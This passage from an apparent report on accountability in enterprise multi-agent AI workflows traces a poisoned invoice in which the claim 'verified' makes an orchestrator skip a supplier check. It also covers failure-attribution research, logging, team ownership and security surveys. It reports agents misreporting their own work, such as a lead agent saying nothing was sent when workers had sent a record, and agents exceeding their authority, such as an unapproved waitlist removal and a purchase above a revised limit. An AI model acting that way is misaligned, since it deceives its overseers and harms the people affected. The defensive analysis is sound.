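A full trace, the invoice's text and every message would show that the orchestrator read "verified" and then skipped the supplier check, but they would not establish that the word caused the skip. The orchestrator might have dropped the vendor because the list was too long, or because it already had the vendor's name from an earlier run.

Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) argue in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* that reading a finished transcript is not enough to distinguish a cause from something that merely occurred alongside the failure. For example, in a benchmark of attacks on agents that they analysed, 84.6 percent of the labelled tasks placed the attack in a service's response. The fact that 84.9 percent of the successful attacks arrived that way therefore does not show that this channel is especially dangerous.

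They propose an experiment instead. The investigator restores the agent to the moment before the decision, changes only the suspected part of its history, and lets it continue. Here, the investigator would restore the orchestrator to just after it received the list, delete the word "verified", and see whether it now sends the vendor to the supplier. Because a model's choices vary, each version usually needs more than one run.

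Restoring the agent faithfully is hard. Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved 24 mid-run states of a test environment in which tools failed at random, then continued each with a fixed program in place of a model so that only the environment could vary. Five copies restored from the same snapshot always agreed with one another, but they differed from the original run in 9 of the 24 states when tools failed 5 percent of the time, and in 20 when tools failed 20 percent of the time. The snapshots had omitted the position of the random-number generator, and saving it removed every difference. An investigator who compared only the copies would have trusted a faulty replay. However, the final scores never changed, so the experiment does not show that such differences would lead to a wrong diagnosis.

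A company would need a test copy of its accounting system to replay the payment safely, and it could not restore the supplier's agent.

### Finding the agent and step at fault

An ordinary program often stops with an error message at the point of failure, whereas an agent can fail silently and produce a wrong or unsafe result later, as *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) notes. Researchers have therefore tried to automate the search for the step that went wrong. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, defined the problem and built a benchmark called Who&When from 184 failures of 127 multi-agent systems. Let *Z*(τ) be 1 if a run τ fails and 0 if it succeeds, and let τ⁽ⁱ'ᵗ⁾ be the same run after someone corrects agent *i*'s action at step *t* and lets the later steps follow from the correction. The mistake is decisive if

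*Z*(τ) = 1 and *Z*(τ⁽ⁱ'ᵗ⁾) = 0

If several mistakes qualify, the earliest one counts. For the wrongful payment, that is probably the intake agent's entry.

*Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a different rule. If a later component is responsible for catching a mistake and fails to, the decisive step is that missed check. Under this rule, the orchestrator would be at fault if its job included making sure the supplier checked every vendor. Two careful investigators could therefore read the same trace and blame different agents.

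Zhang and colleagues had language models look for the mistake in each log by reading it all at once, reading it step by step, or repeatedly choosing which half contained the mistake. The table compares their best figures with results from 2026.

| Benchmark | Method | Right agent (%) | Right step (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who&When, all logs | Best 2025 figures | 53.5 | 14.2 |
| Who&When, shorter logs | EMFA, running GPT-4o | 66.7 | 50.0 |
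| Who&When, shorter logs | GPT-5.6 Terra, direct prompt | 65.1 | 52.4 |
| Who&When, longer logs | EMFA, running GPT-4o | 74.1 | 32.8 |
| Who&When, longer logs | Claude Opus 4.8, direct prompt | 78.6 | 39.3 |
| Who&When, longer logs | Claude Opus 5, direct prompt | 82.1 | 35.7 |
| TraceElephant | Agent that can rerun the system | 66.7 | 33.3 |
| LongRCA Bench | RCTA | 51.1 | 24.1 |

*Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Liao, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) introduces EMFA, which traces a failed result back through the steps that supplied its information. It selects up to four suspect steps and uses a model to judge whether correcting each one would have prevented the failure. EMFA does not rerun anything, so it is still open to Pakhomov and Nijkamp's objection.

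The direct-prompt figures are from *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026). They cover 63 shorter logs and 28 longer ones, so one longer log changes a score by 3.6 points, and the two Claude models differ by only one log in that group. Newer models with a simple prompt do about as well as an older model with an elaborate method. The study also found that small open models contain more information about the faulty step than appears in their answers. With a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on the shorter logs, a simple classifier using the model's internal state found the right step 47.6 percent of the time, compared with 14.3 percent for the best prompt.

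On the longer Who&When logs, which probably resemble enterprise workflows more closely, the methods in the table identify the right agent more often but the right step less often. *LongRCA Bench* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) contains 1,140 failures with an average of 156 steps. The decisive mistake came a median of 48 steps before the end. The paper's method, RCTA, retrieves suspicious steps and compares each with the handoff instruction that preceded it, to judge whether the agent introduced the error or inherited it. RCTA identified the responsible agent's role 51.1 percent of the time, compared with 40.3 percent for always guessing the most common role for each type of task.

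People also find it hard to identify where a failure began. When two annotators for *LongRCA Bench* independently labelled the same run, they chose the same step only 40.3 percent of the time and the same role 66.1 percent of the time. Some of the software's apparent errors may be cases where the starting point is ambiguous.

Much higher scores have been reported for artificial failures. In *RecordRoute*, Duan, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a small program on labelled failures to rank the steps of a run by their wording. The program found the exact step in 90.9 percent of runs into which researchers had inserted an error, but in only 27.1 percent of the natural failures in TraceElephant, the benchmark by Chen and colleagues. On agent software it had not seen in training, the program did no better overall than always choosing the last step.

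The failures in all these benchmarks are ordinary ones, such as a wrong answer to a research question. An attacker might write planted text that also misleads the investigating model. The auditor that Laws and colleagues tested identified attackers, but it was told in advance that exactly one agent was malicious. For now, a company can use these tools to suggest where to look, but the step a tool identifies is too weak a basis for deciding who was at fault.

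### Sensitive data in one place

A complete trace of the payment would contain the outsider's account number at least five times: in the email, the intake agent's list, the orchestrator's context, the message to the payment agent and the call to the accounting system. It would also contain the real vendors' bank details and the kind of unnecessary private information that El Yagoubi and colleagues found in messages between agents. Yang and colleagues warn that a monitor with a wide view can reconstruct more of an attack but concentrates sensitive data and control in one place.

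OpenTelemetry's conventions leave out the model's instructions and messages by default, so a standard trace shows that the intake agent read the mailbox but not what the email contained. This protects privacy but makes failures harder to diagnose. Chen and colleagues tested the same method with and without the inputs each agent had received, and it found the right step 30 percent of the time with them and 19 percent without. They also judged that developers could not reliably diagnose at least 21 percent of the Who&When failures from the agents' outputs alone.

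Masking might offer a compromise. When Duan and colleagues hid the original task and the content words in each step, their program still found 86.8 percent of the inserted errors. This is encouraging, but it may only mean that inserted errors have a recognisable form, and companies need to find natural failures. A simpler measure is to put the email's message ID in the trace and leave the text in the mail system, under that system's access rules. Companies can also collect full content only for agents that move money or change records, following Goli's advice to match the evidence to the risk. Labels in the `baggage` field need similar care because they can travel to every later system, including a supplier's.

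### Logs that an attacker can change

An agent's description of its own work is weak evidence. In the immunization-record case described earlier, the lead agent reported that nothing had been sent, although two workers had sent the record. An attacker who takes over the orchestrator's server could also edit its log. Yang and colleagues include the service that collects traces among the shared components an attacker might control.

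One safeguard is to have software separate from the agents write the record. To build TraceElephant, Chen and colleagues placed a program between the agents and their models to capture every request and response without changing the agents. They wanted complete records rather than protection from attackers, but an agent that misdescribes its work in a summary cannot change what such a program has already captured. The program's own storage still needs protection.

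The signed message chain that Laws and colleagues tested exposes later changes to a message, but it does not protect a system's own log. Separate logs help because an attacker who deletes the twelfth entry from the orchestrator's log would also have to change the accounting system's copy. A company loses that protection if it moves all its logs into one central store that the agents' servers can edit.

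### More records than anyone can read

Three experts spent 84 hours in total labelling the 184 failures in Who&When, or about 27 minutes per failure. At that rate, reviewing 200 runs a day would take about 90 hours of work, so a company can examine only a small share by hand.

Software can shorten the search once someone knows that a run failed. Duan and colleagues' program ranked the faulty step among its top three 77.8 percent of the time on CatchBench, another set of natural failures. These runs averaged only about nine steps, so three random guesses would have included the faulty step 34.6 percent of the time. The program takes about 9 milliseconds per run on an ordinary processor. But it can help only after someone notices the failure, which took three weeks in the payment example.

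Shared identifiers make a different kind of check possible, one that does not require anyone to read the messages. If the logs record the vendor number and the task ID at each step, the company can run this query before it releases each batch:

```
list every batch entry
that has no completed vendor check under the same task
```

The query would have returned the twelfth entry at 10:07, more than four hours before the finance manager approved the batch. It works only for rules that someone has written down, and only if the supplier's agent made the checks it reports.

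## Who answers for a workflow that crosses several teams

The query that would have caught the unchecked vendor needs records from both the AI platform team and the finance systems team. Neither team had an obvious reason to write it, because each team's own part worked. Someone responsible for the whole payment, from the first email to the bank transfer, would have had a reason, but companies often divide the work so that nobody has that job.

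### How ownership splits

A business unit commissions an agent, a platform team runs it, an identity team issues its access, and the owners of each application decide which tools it can use. Security staff watch for alerts, and procurement staff hold the contracts with suppliers. Deloitte describes a similar spread among executives, with the heads of security, technology, information and data all having a say in AI.

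Vendors can also add agents to software a company already uses, without any team asking for them. Reid and colleagues observe that suppliers of office software bring agents to non-technical staff by default. ServiceNow's default settings also connected agents to one another, often without administrators realising.

The table shows how the teams in the vendor-payment workflow might have approved their parts before the poisoned invoice arrived.

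| Team | What it approved | What it assumed |
|---|---|---|
| Accounts payable | An intake agent that lists invoices and the status of each account | Someone checks the accounts later |
| AI platform | An orchestrator that sends unverified vendors to the supplier | "Verified" means that someone has checked the account |
| Identity | A token that lets the payment agent create drafts | The drafts contain checked accounts |
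| Finance systems | Release of a batch after the finance manager approves it | The manager can see any problem |
| Procurement | A contract for vendor checks | Every vendor goes to the supplier |
| Security | Alerts for failed logins and unusual traffic | A fraudulent payment would look unusual |

Each approval is reasonable by itself. The problem is that the orchestrator treats the word "verified" as proof, when it only repeats a claim on the invoice. Reid and colleagues call this semantic divergence and discuss it mainly as a risk between organisations. For example, a field labelled "authorised" can pass a format check at both organisations and still mean something different at each.

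Together, the teams created a rule that none of them had seen or would have approved. It lets an account number from an email enter a payment batch unchecked if the sender writes that it has been checked.

### Three levels of control

Reid and colleagues' framework sorts deployments by the minimum set of rules that binds any two interacting agents:

- Under singular governance, one organisation controls every agent and can change any of them.
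- Under federated governance, several organisations follow agreed rules, but each controls only its own agents. The participants may write the rules together, or a marketplace operator may set them.
- In open environments, no shared authority exists, and the safest assumption is that any other agent may be hostile.

A company normally chooses its level when it decides where to use an agent, but it can change level without noticing. For example, a service designed for human customers becomes part of a larger system of agents when a customer sends an agent instead.

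A notice from the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) describes such a case, which ABC News had reported. An AI assistant changed a gym's booking system to reserve classes further ahead than the gym allowed, and removed another customer from a waiting list. The user had not explicitly approved the removal, and the assistant could not reverse it. The gym and the assistant's operator had no agreed rules, so the gym's main protection would have been stricter checks in its own booking system.

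The payment workflow includes all three levels. The intake agent reads mail from anyone, including invoices that an outside agent may have written, so it works in an open environment. The vendor check is federated, because the company and the supplier each control one side under a contract. The handoff from the orchestrator to the payment agent looks singular because both agents belong to the company.

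Reid and colleagues use "organisation" to mean any unit with its own authority, including a division or a team. If the platform team cannot change the payment agent and the finance systems team cannot change the orchestrator, the two teams need agreed rules much as two companies would. This may be the framework's most useful idea for a large company, where sharing an employer can make it easy to miss that no one person controls both ends of a handoff. Unlike separate companies, the teams can have a senior executive settle their disputes.

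### Who can act on each practice

Reid and colleagues examine four governance practices. The table adapts their controls to show who can act at each level.

| Practice | One organisation | Several under agreed rules | Open environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution: tracing an outcome to the agents and principals behind it | The company logs each step and gives every agent a named owner | Partners share an identity system and a log that reveals tampering | The company can rely only on its own records and on standards that others adopt voluntarily |
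| Authorisation: keeping each agent within its principal's mandate | The company narrows authority at handoffs and rechecks it before each privileged action | Partners define terms such as "place order" and allow time to cancel | The company limits its own agent's tools and treats requests as untrusted |
| Oversight: keeping people able to follow and stop the work | The company limits each reviewer's load and lets reviewers stop agents | Partners report incidents to one another and monitor patterns across firms | The company monitors its own agents |
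| Evaluation: establishing that the system is fit for its purpose | The company tests all the agents together | Partners run joint tests | The company's testers play hostile counterparties |

Attribution can fail because records are missing, because the decisive step is hard to find in complete records, or because there is no decisive step and the harm came from many reasonable actions. Reid and colleagues treat the first two as record-keeping problems. That seems too optimistic about the second, since both people and software often disagree about which step in a complete log was faulty. When there is no decisive step, Reid and colleagues can attribute the harm only to the whole group of agents, so a company still doesn't know who has to fix it. They therefore suggest assigning accountability in advance to roles, such as the system's owner or the person who approves its actions.

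An investigator may identify the agent at fault but not the person behind it if people share an account, or if the agent serves many people without recording whom each task was for. When a workflow extends into another company, signed records at least commit each partner to its account of what happened.

Reid and colleagues illustrate authorisation between companies with a company's purchasing agent that may spend $20,000 on servers. During several days of negotiation, the company corrects the limit to $10,000. The agent checks its limit only at the start, so it closes a deal above the new one. The company cannot cancel the deal on its own and has to use the marketplace's dispute process. Rechecking the agent's authority before it committed would have prevented the purchase without any help from the seller.

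Oversight depends on people having time to think. Reid and colleagues propose capping each reviewer's workload and measuring how long approvals wait and how often reviewers catch errors inserted as a test. When a workflow crosses companies, each partner may see only a small local anomaly, so partners need to tell one another about incidents that might have spread.

To test the workflow, the company can inject faults at its own handoffs, such as a corrupted list or two contradictory tool results. It can't copy the supplier's agent into its test system, so it needs the supplier to take part or has to build a stand-in. A test with a stand-in is only as reliable as the company's guesses about how the supplier's agent works.

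The framework is a way to sort problems and identify who can act on them. Reid and colleagues do not test whether companies that use it have fewer failures, and some of the shared infrastructure it needs is immature. For example, they note that identity systems from different vendors may not work together and that no institution is clearly responsible for connecting them.

### Duties of the customer and the provider

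Part of the company's own workflow may also run on a provider's computers. OpenAI divides the duties according to who operates each component.

| Arrangement | Customer's duties | Provider's duties |
|---|---|---|
| The customer runs the agent | The runtime, credentials and access controls | The model service and the data sent to it |
| The provider runs the agent platform | Deciding who may use the agent, what it may access and when it needs approval | The security of the service, separation between customers, and protection of any credentials it stores |
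| Each runs part of the system | Connectors and gateways on its own infrastructure | The components it hosts, such as a remote harness |

The customer remains responsible for a connector it runs, even when the provider's agent sends the request. If the AI platform team moved the orchestrator to a provider's platform, the finance systems team would still have to secure the accounting system's MCP server.

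ServiceNow supplied a fix for the impersonation flaw, but left customers to change the default settings behind the failure in the support-ticket test. Dividing responsibility between provider and customer in this way can favour the provider, because customers had to answer for settings that ServiceNow had chosen.

OpenAI holds whoever deployed the agent responsible for the outcome. This position serves OpenAI's interests as a provider, but it also fits the fact that only the customer knows what the agent is supposed to achieve. Customers may be unable to inspect some of the provider's controls, so OpenAI advises them to find out what evidence the provider can supply.

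This division covers one customer and one provider. The vendor-checking supplier may use its own model provider, with which the paying company has no contract. If that provider leaks the vendors' bank details, the company has to go through the supplier to learn what happened.

### Advice from the Five Eyes agencies

The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) is joint advice from six cyber security agencies in the Five Eyes countries (Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States). CISA (2026), one of the two American agencies, announced it on 1 May.

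In one scenario that closely resembles the payment workflow, several agents work together on a task such as approving payments and get the wrong result. Each agent has a limited role, and fragmented logs make it hard to tell which component or design choice caused the error and who is responsible.

In another scenario, a company gives a procurement agent broad access to finance systems, email and contracts, and reviews its permissions only at deployment. Other agents gradually come to rely on its output. An attacker then compromises a minor tool that the procurement agent uses, and can change contracts and approve payments under a trusted identity. The first approval may have been sound for an agent working alone, but nobody reviewed it when other agents started to depend on it.

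The agencies advise organisations to define legal accountability and risk ownership in their policies and clearly assign responsibility for errors. The system's designers or operators, never the agent, should decide when an action needs human approval. The agencies do not specify which team should own the risk, and deciding that is the hard part for the company in the example.

Their technical advice would make ownership easier to enforce. Each agent should have its own identity in a trusted registry, and systems should refuse any agent not listed there. Operators should regularly compare the registry with the agents that are running. One log should cover all exchanges between agents, and agents should have no write access to logs. Each delegation should have an expiry time and a record of who granted it.

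The agencies also recommend analysing the whole system with System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a safety-engineering method. The analyst starts with a loss to prevent, maps who or what controls each step, and asks how each control could cause harm by being missing, wrong or badly timed. For the payment workflow, the loss is money sent to the wrong account, and one control is the orchestrator's request for a vendor check. Asking what happens if the orchestrator doesn't send that request brings up the case of the twelfth vendor. An analysis of each agent's permissions could easily miss that case, because skipping a check requires no permission.

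The agencies' stricter advice is that organisations use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. A workflow that handles bank details and leads to payments hardly qualifies, even if a manager approves each batch. A company that builds one anyway accepts a risk that six government agencies advise against, and a named person should make that decision. The guidance contains no measurements of how well its advice works, but unlike the sponsors of most surveys on the subject, the agencies have no product to sell.

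### What surveys show about owners and inventories

*Identity and Access Gaps in the Age of Autonomous AI* (Baron, 2026) reports a survey of 228 IT and security professionals that the Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit industry body, ran in January. Aembit, which sells access management for agents, paid for the survey and helped write the questions.

One question asked which team was mainly responsible for how agents log in and access systems. Security came first with 28 percent, followed by development or engineering with 21, IT with 19 and identity teams with 9. At least 77 percent of respondents therefore named a main owner, and only 9 percent reported no clear one. Baron concludes that no single team owns agent access, but the answers show only that different companies give the job to different teams, not that ownership is fragmented within each company.

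When asked who is responsible if an agent does something unintended, 28 percent of respondents named security or IT teams, again the most common answer, and 25 percent named development teams. Only 18 percent named business or product owners, 9 percent said that several teams share responsibility, and 15 percent were unsure. In addition, 63 percent agreed that different teams describe agents inconsistently, which makes misunderstandings like the one over "verified" more likely.

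A separate Cloud Security Alliance survey asked what share of respondents' agents had a defined owner and found larger gaps. Only 15 percent of respondents said that more than three-quarters of their agents had one. The most common answer, given by 34 percent, was between 26 and 50 percent of agents. *Enterprise AI Security Starts With AI Agents*, from Zenity, which sells security for agents, promotes the same survey and adds that 54 percent of respondents reported between 1 and 100 unsanctioned agents.

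Sixty-nine percent of Baron's respondents agreed that they could trace an agent's actions to the context or person that started them, but only 25 percent agreed strongly. A respondent thinking of one agent and one user could truthfully agree and still be unable to trace a payment through five systems.

Other surveys covered visibility or proof. Backslash Security's *The 2026 SANS AI Survey*, Security MEA's *Agentic AI Surge Exposes Growing Security Gaps*, Çıtak (2026) and Stojan (2026), in *When an AI agent acts on its own, who answers for it?*, describe four of these surveys, each sponsored or co-produced by a company that sells security products.

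| Reported by | Company involved | Who answered | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backslash Security | Backslash | Security practitioners | 63 percent cannot see where AI is running or what it can reach |
| Security MEA | Rubrik | More than 1,600 IT and security leaders | 23 percent have full visibility of their agents |
| Çıtak | Saviynt | 235 senior security leaders at large companies | 92 percent lack full visibility of their AI identities |
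| Stojan | Arkose Labs | 300 enterprise leaders | 26 percent are very confident that they could prove an agent caused an incident |

The share with full visibility is 23 percent in Rubrik's survey and at most 8 percent in another, and Rubrik's report says its own figure is too high. The Cloud Security Alliance found in one survey that 47 percent of organisations had had a security incident involving an agent, while its press release about another survey (2026) gives 65 percent for the past year. The release also reports that 82 percent of enterprises have agents they did not know about.

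Wording can also change as a figure spreads. In Baron's survey, 68 percent of respondents did not say they could "very clearly" distinguish agents' actions from people's. The report's opening summary says that 68 percent "cannot clearly distinguish" them, which wrongly includes anyone who could do so fairly clearly. Stojan cites a later research note in which 68 percent cannot reliably tell them apart in logs. All three versions appear to come from one question, though a reader could take them for separate findings.

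The surveys used different samples and questions, but all found that many companies lack a complete list of their agents. The exact percentages are much weaker evidence, because the sponsors benefit from alarming results and few security teams would claim to meet terms such as "full visibility" for any kind of software. The questions were also about agents and their access, so a company could report an owner for every agent and still have nobody who answers for the payment.

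### Five remedies

| Remedy | Would it have stopped the poisoned invoice? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| One accountable owner for the workflow | Perhaps, if the owner asked who checks each account | The owner may lack power over other teams' systems |
| A register of agents and connections | Only if someone used it to review what each connection carries | It goes out of date |
| A joint review of each new connection | Probably, since the teams would have to define "verified" | It takes time from several teams |
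| Contract terms for logs and incidents | No, but they would help the investigation | The supplier has to agree |
| Joint exercises | Perhaps, if one included a false invoice | They cover only the cases someone thinks of |

These are judgements about one example, as none of the sources measures how much any of the five reduces incidents.

Reid and colleagues recommend a named owner for each agent, and OpenAI recommends one for each deployment. If a company follows this advice agent by agent, the payment workflow gets several owners and the original problem remains, so someone also has to own the whole workflow. New Business, a British business publication, advises companies to settle, before connecting a system to real data, who owns it, approves its access, monitors it, reviews incidents and can stop it. Those may be five different people, so the workflow's owner should at least know who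 they are.

OpenAI's inventory records each deployment's owner, purpose, reachable systems and possible actions. Shapira argues that companies also need a map of which agents communicate and what data passes between them, and that they have to update it continuously because business teams deploy agents without waiting for a review. An entry for one connection might look like this:

```
connection:    intake agent → orchestrator
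carries:       vendor, amount, account, account status
data source:   emailed invoices, which anyone can send
used for:      deciding which vendors the supplier checks
owners:        accounts payable (sender), AI platform (receiver)
```

The weakness is that text from strangers determines who gets checked. The third and fourth lines show this, but a list of agents alone would not.

In the joint review, the teams on both sides of a connection could read the entry and agree on what each field means. OpenAI recommends testing capabilities in combination as well as separately. It also recommends blocking new functions until their owner has reviewed them. This advice also matters for agents that vendors add to existing software, because the update may be the company's only chance to review those agents.

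Contracts can extend some of this to the supplier. Useful terms would give the company access to the supplier's records of its vendor checks, set a deadline for reporting incidents, define what "verified" covers, and require notice before the supplier changes its agent or passes work to a subcontractor. Reid and colleagues also recommend agreeing in advance on how the parties will jointly respond to a data leak and who will settle disputes. A small customer may not be able to negotiate such terms with a large provider. A contract also helps only its parties, and the Australian agency that waited 12 weeks to learn that an OpenAI agent had accessed its files was an outsider to the evaluation.

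Joint exercises show whether the other four remedies work under pressure. The company could send a harmless test invoice with a false account through a copy of the workflow, then time how long the teams take to find the source, cancel the delegated work and reach someone at the supplier. Reid and colleagues also suggest asking reviewers to reconstruct a finished workflow and measuring their accuracy and the time they take. The accounts payable, platform and finance systems teams would soon discover whether their identifiers match.

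### Whether a central owner would slow everything down

Giving one person responsibility for a workflow could create a backlog of changes awaiting approval. Reid and colleagues report that many agent systems never get past the experimental stage because risk assessors will not approve behaviour they cannot fully describe. A central owner who had to approve every change might also stall systems.

The time involved is considerable. Suppose a company adds or changes 20 connections a month, and each review takes two hours from each of three teams:

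20 × 2 × 3 = 120 hours a month

That is about three-quarters of one full-time job. If only a quarter of the changes involve money, confidential data or an outside party, and standing rules cover the rest, the reviews take 30 hours. Reid and colleagues propose sorting agents' actions in a similar way, with automated rules for low-risk, reversible actions and human review for the rest. The sorting can go wrong because a change that seems minor to one team, such as a new status field, may matter a great deal to the next team.

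Some evidence supports automating routine control. IBM, working with Oxford Economics, surveyed 2,000 technology executives in 33 geographies between January and April 2026. According to ITPro's *CIOs and CTOs are making high-stakes decisions with incomplete information*, the risk of incidents rose with AI use at companies that relied on manual governance, while companies that built controls into their AI systems had 25 percent fewer incidents. Those companies may also have been better run in other ways, and IBM sells governance software. The result is still a reason to have software enforce the owner's decisions instead of asking the owner to repeat them.

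No owner can understand the mailbox, the orchestrator, the accounting system and the supplier's service equally well, so technical decisions should stay with the teams that know each system. The owner's job is to make sure that someone is responsible for every assumption one team makes about another's work. In the payment workflow, the owner can do this without knowing the code, by asking the platform team what it takes "verified" to mean and then asking accounts payable whether that is right.

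A greater danger is an owner who gets blamed when the workflow fails but cannot stop it. The owner needs the right to pause the orchestrator and freeze a batch without the agreement of the platform and finance systems teams. Restarting the work could require the owner and both teams to agree, because a late payment usually costs less than a wrong one. The head of accounts payable would probably be a good owner, because that department commissioned the work and knows what a proper payment looks like. The finance manager would be a worse choice, because they would be judging their own batch approvals.
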